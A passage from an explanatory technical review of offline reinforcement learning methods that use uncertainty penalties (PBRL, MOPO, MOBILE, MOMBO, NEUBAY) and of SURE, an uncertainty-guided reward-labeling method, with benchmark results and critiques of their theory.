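| PBRL | ensemble of 10 Q-networks | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| PBRL-Prior | the same, with fixed random networks added | 76.7 | not reported |

PBRL had a higher average than every baseline in the table, but the comparison left out EDAC, a concurrent method that also uses an ensemble of Q-networks. PBRL's advantage also varied across tasks. On the hand tasks learned from human demonstrations, it scored 35 on the pen task and less than 1 on the other three. Bai and colleagues point out that the demonstrators' decisions may have depended on information missing from the recorded state, which can violate compliance.

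Removing parts of the algorithm showed that little of the linear theory carries over. Without the invented records, performance was poor. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights, which controls unfamiliar predictions in ridge regression, did not fix this at either of the two strengths tested. Setting the invented targets to 0, the exact analogue of ridge regression, pulled the values of logged actions towards 0 as well.

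The spread behaved roughly as a width should. On the Walker2d robot, it was smallest for logged actions, slightly larger after a small random change to them, and large after a big change or for random actions. PBRL was moderately slower to train than CQL, taking 52 seconds per thousand gradient steps compared with 30.

### How often the penalties cover the error

PEVI's theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) measures how often this holds for methods that train networks to predict the next state and then learn from simulated transitions. One such method, MOPO, uses the uncertainty of the predicted next state as its penalty. Another, MOBILE, draws ten possible next states, passes each through the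 Q-network and uses the spread of the resulting targets.

They object that MOBILE's penalty is itself a noisy estimate, which slows learning and requires a larger multiplier. Even for a normal distribution, the standard deviation of ten draws is typically off by about 23 per cent, and the same arithmetic applies to an ensemble of ten networks.

Instead of sampling next states, MOMBO describes the next state by a mean and a variance and updates both through each layer of the Q-network. The update is simple for a linear layer if we ignore correlations between units, as MOMBO does. The usual nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with 0, and if its input is normal, the mean and variance of the output have a known formula. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO then treats that output as normal too, which avoids sampling noise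 but introduces an approximation error.

The table averages their results over 12 D4RL locomotion tasks. They checked the penalties on state–action pairs from ten evaluation episodes per run.

| Method | Penalty at least as large as the error | Final score | Average score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6% of cases | 67.6 | 57.5 |
| MOBILE | 33% | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| MOMBO | 41% | 79.5 | 70.5 |

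Even the best penalty was at least as large as the error in fewer than half the cases. On average, the penalty was smaller than the error in all 12 tasks for all three methods. The policies still scored well, so their performance can't be due to valid lower bounds. Removing the sampling noise made learning faster but did not raise the final score. For comparison, PBRL's published scores on the same 12 tasks average 67.

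Akgül and colleagues also criticise the D4RL benchmark because researchers have tuned penalty multipliers on it by running the policies in the simulator, which an offline learner can't do. They therefore compared MOMBO, MOBILE and MOPO with one shared multiplier on a different benchmark, which mixes data from a random policy and a better one. When the better policy supplied only 1 per cent of the data, MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

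*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) presents NEUBAY, which learns from an ensemble of models without subtracting a penalty. On D4RL, adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 made little difference, and coefficients of 1 or 5 generally lowered the scores. NEUBAY still uses layer normalisation, which limits the size of the predictions and so keeps errors from compounding, and a cutoff based on uncertainty. The result is therefore evidence against large penalties on these benchmarks, but not against measuring uncertainty.

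### Choosing which rewards to label

Widths can also guide which missing rewards to collect. Some logs record transitions without rewards because each reward requires an expert's judgement. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (November 2026) studies which transitions to send to the expert when the budget covers only a few.

The method fits the rewards by ridge regression on the labelled transitions and subtracts a multiple of the width σ, computed from a covariance matrix of those transitions alone. It fills in the missing rewards with these lower bounds and then runs an offline learner on the whole log. With PEVI as the learner, the paper bounds the loss by a term that depends only on the log plus

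(2α/(1 − γ)) √( E_π⋆[ σ² ] ),

where α is the confidence radius for the rewards and γ the discount factor. Labels can reduce only this last term.

A new label can be more useful on a state–action pair with a smaller width if the best policy visits that pair more often. Suppose the best policy spends 90 per cent of its time on a pair with four labels and 1 per cent on a pair with none. With λ = 1, another label lowers the first pair's squared width from 0.20 to 0.17 and the second's from 1 to 0.5. Weighted by the time spent on each pair, the reductions are 0.03 and 0.005, so the pair that already has four labels should get the next one.

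The best policy is unknown, so SURE, the paper's selection rule, estimates which transitions matter. It uses the transitions with the highest current value estimates as targets. For each candidate transition, it computes how strongly the features that the current policy would encounter afterwards overlap with the targets' features. It then normalises these overlaps, mixes in a small share of the log's distribution, and multiplies the result by σ²/(1 + σ²).

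The part of the bound that depends only on the log isn't justified, because pessimism doesn't constrain the best policy for the estimated rewards. The paper replaces the widths along that policy's path with the largest width among logged transitions, arguing that pessimism keeps the learned policy close to the log. If the best policy needs a drug that no patient received, the largest logged width can shrink to 0 while the loss stays constant.

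The first experiments used small linear MDPs with known features and 4,096 unlabelled transitions. With 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95 per cent of the return available with all rewards, compared with 132 for random labelling. The other experiments used learned features in four control tasks, with implicit Q-learning (IQL) in place of PEVI, so they tested the widths for the rewards but not PEVI's own penalty.

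In a large maze with about 4 million transitions, SURE reached the 95 per cent level with 0.15 per cent of the labels, or about 6,000, while random labelling needed 2.88 per cent. For the HalfCheetah robot, SURE needed 0.71 per cent and random labelling 7.06 per cent. Choosing transitions by width alone took 19 times as many labels as SURE in the large maze and 3.5 times as many for the robot. SURE kept its advantage over random labelling when CQL or TD3-BC replaced IQL in the two tasks tested. In the large maze, SURE used about 20 times as much computation as random labelling but needed about a thirtieth as many labels to reach 90 per cent of the full-label return.
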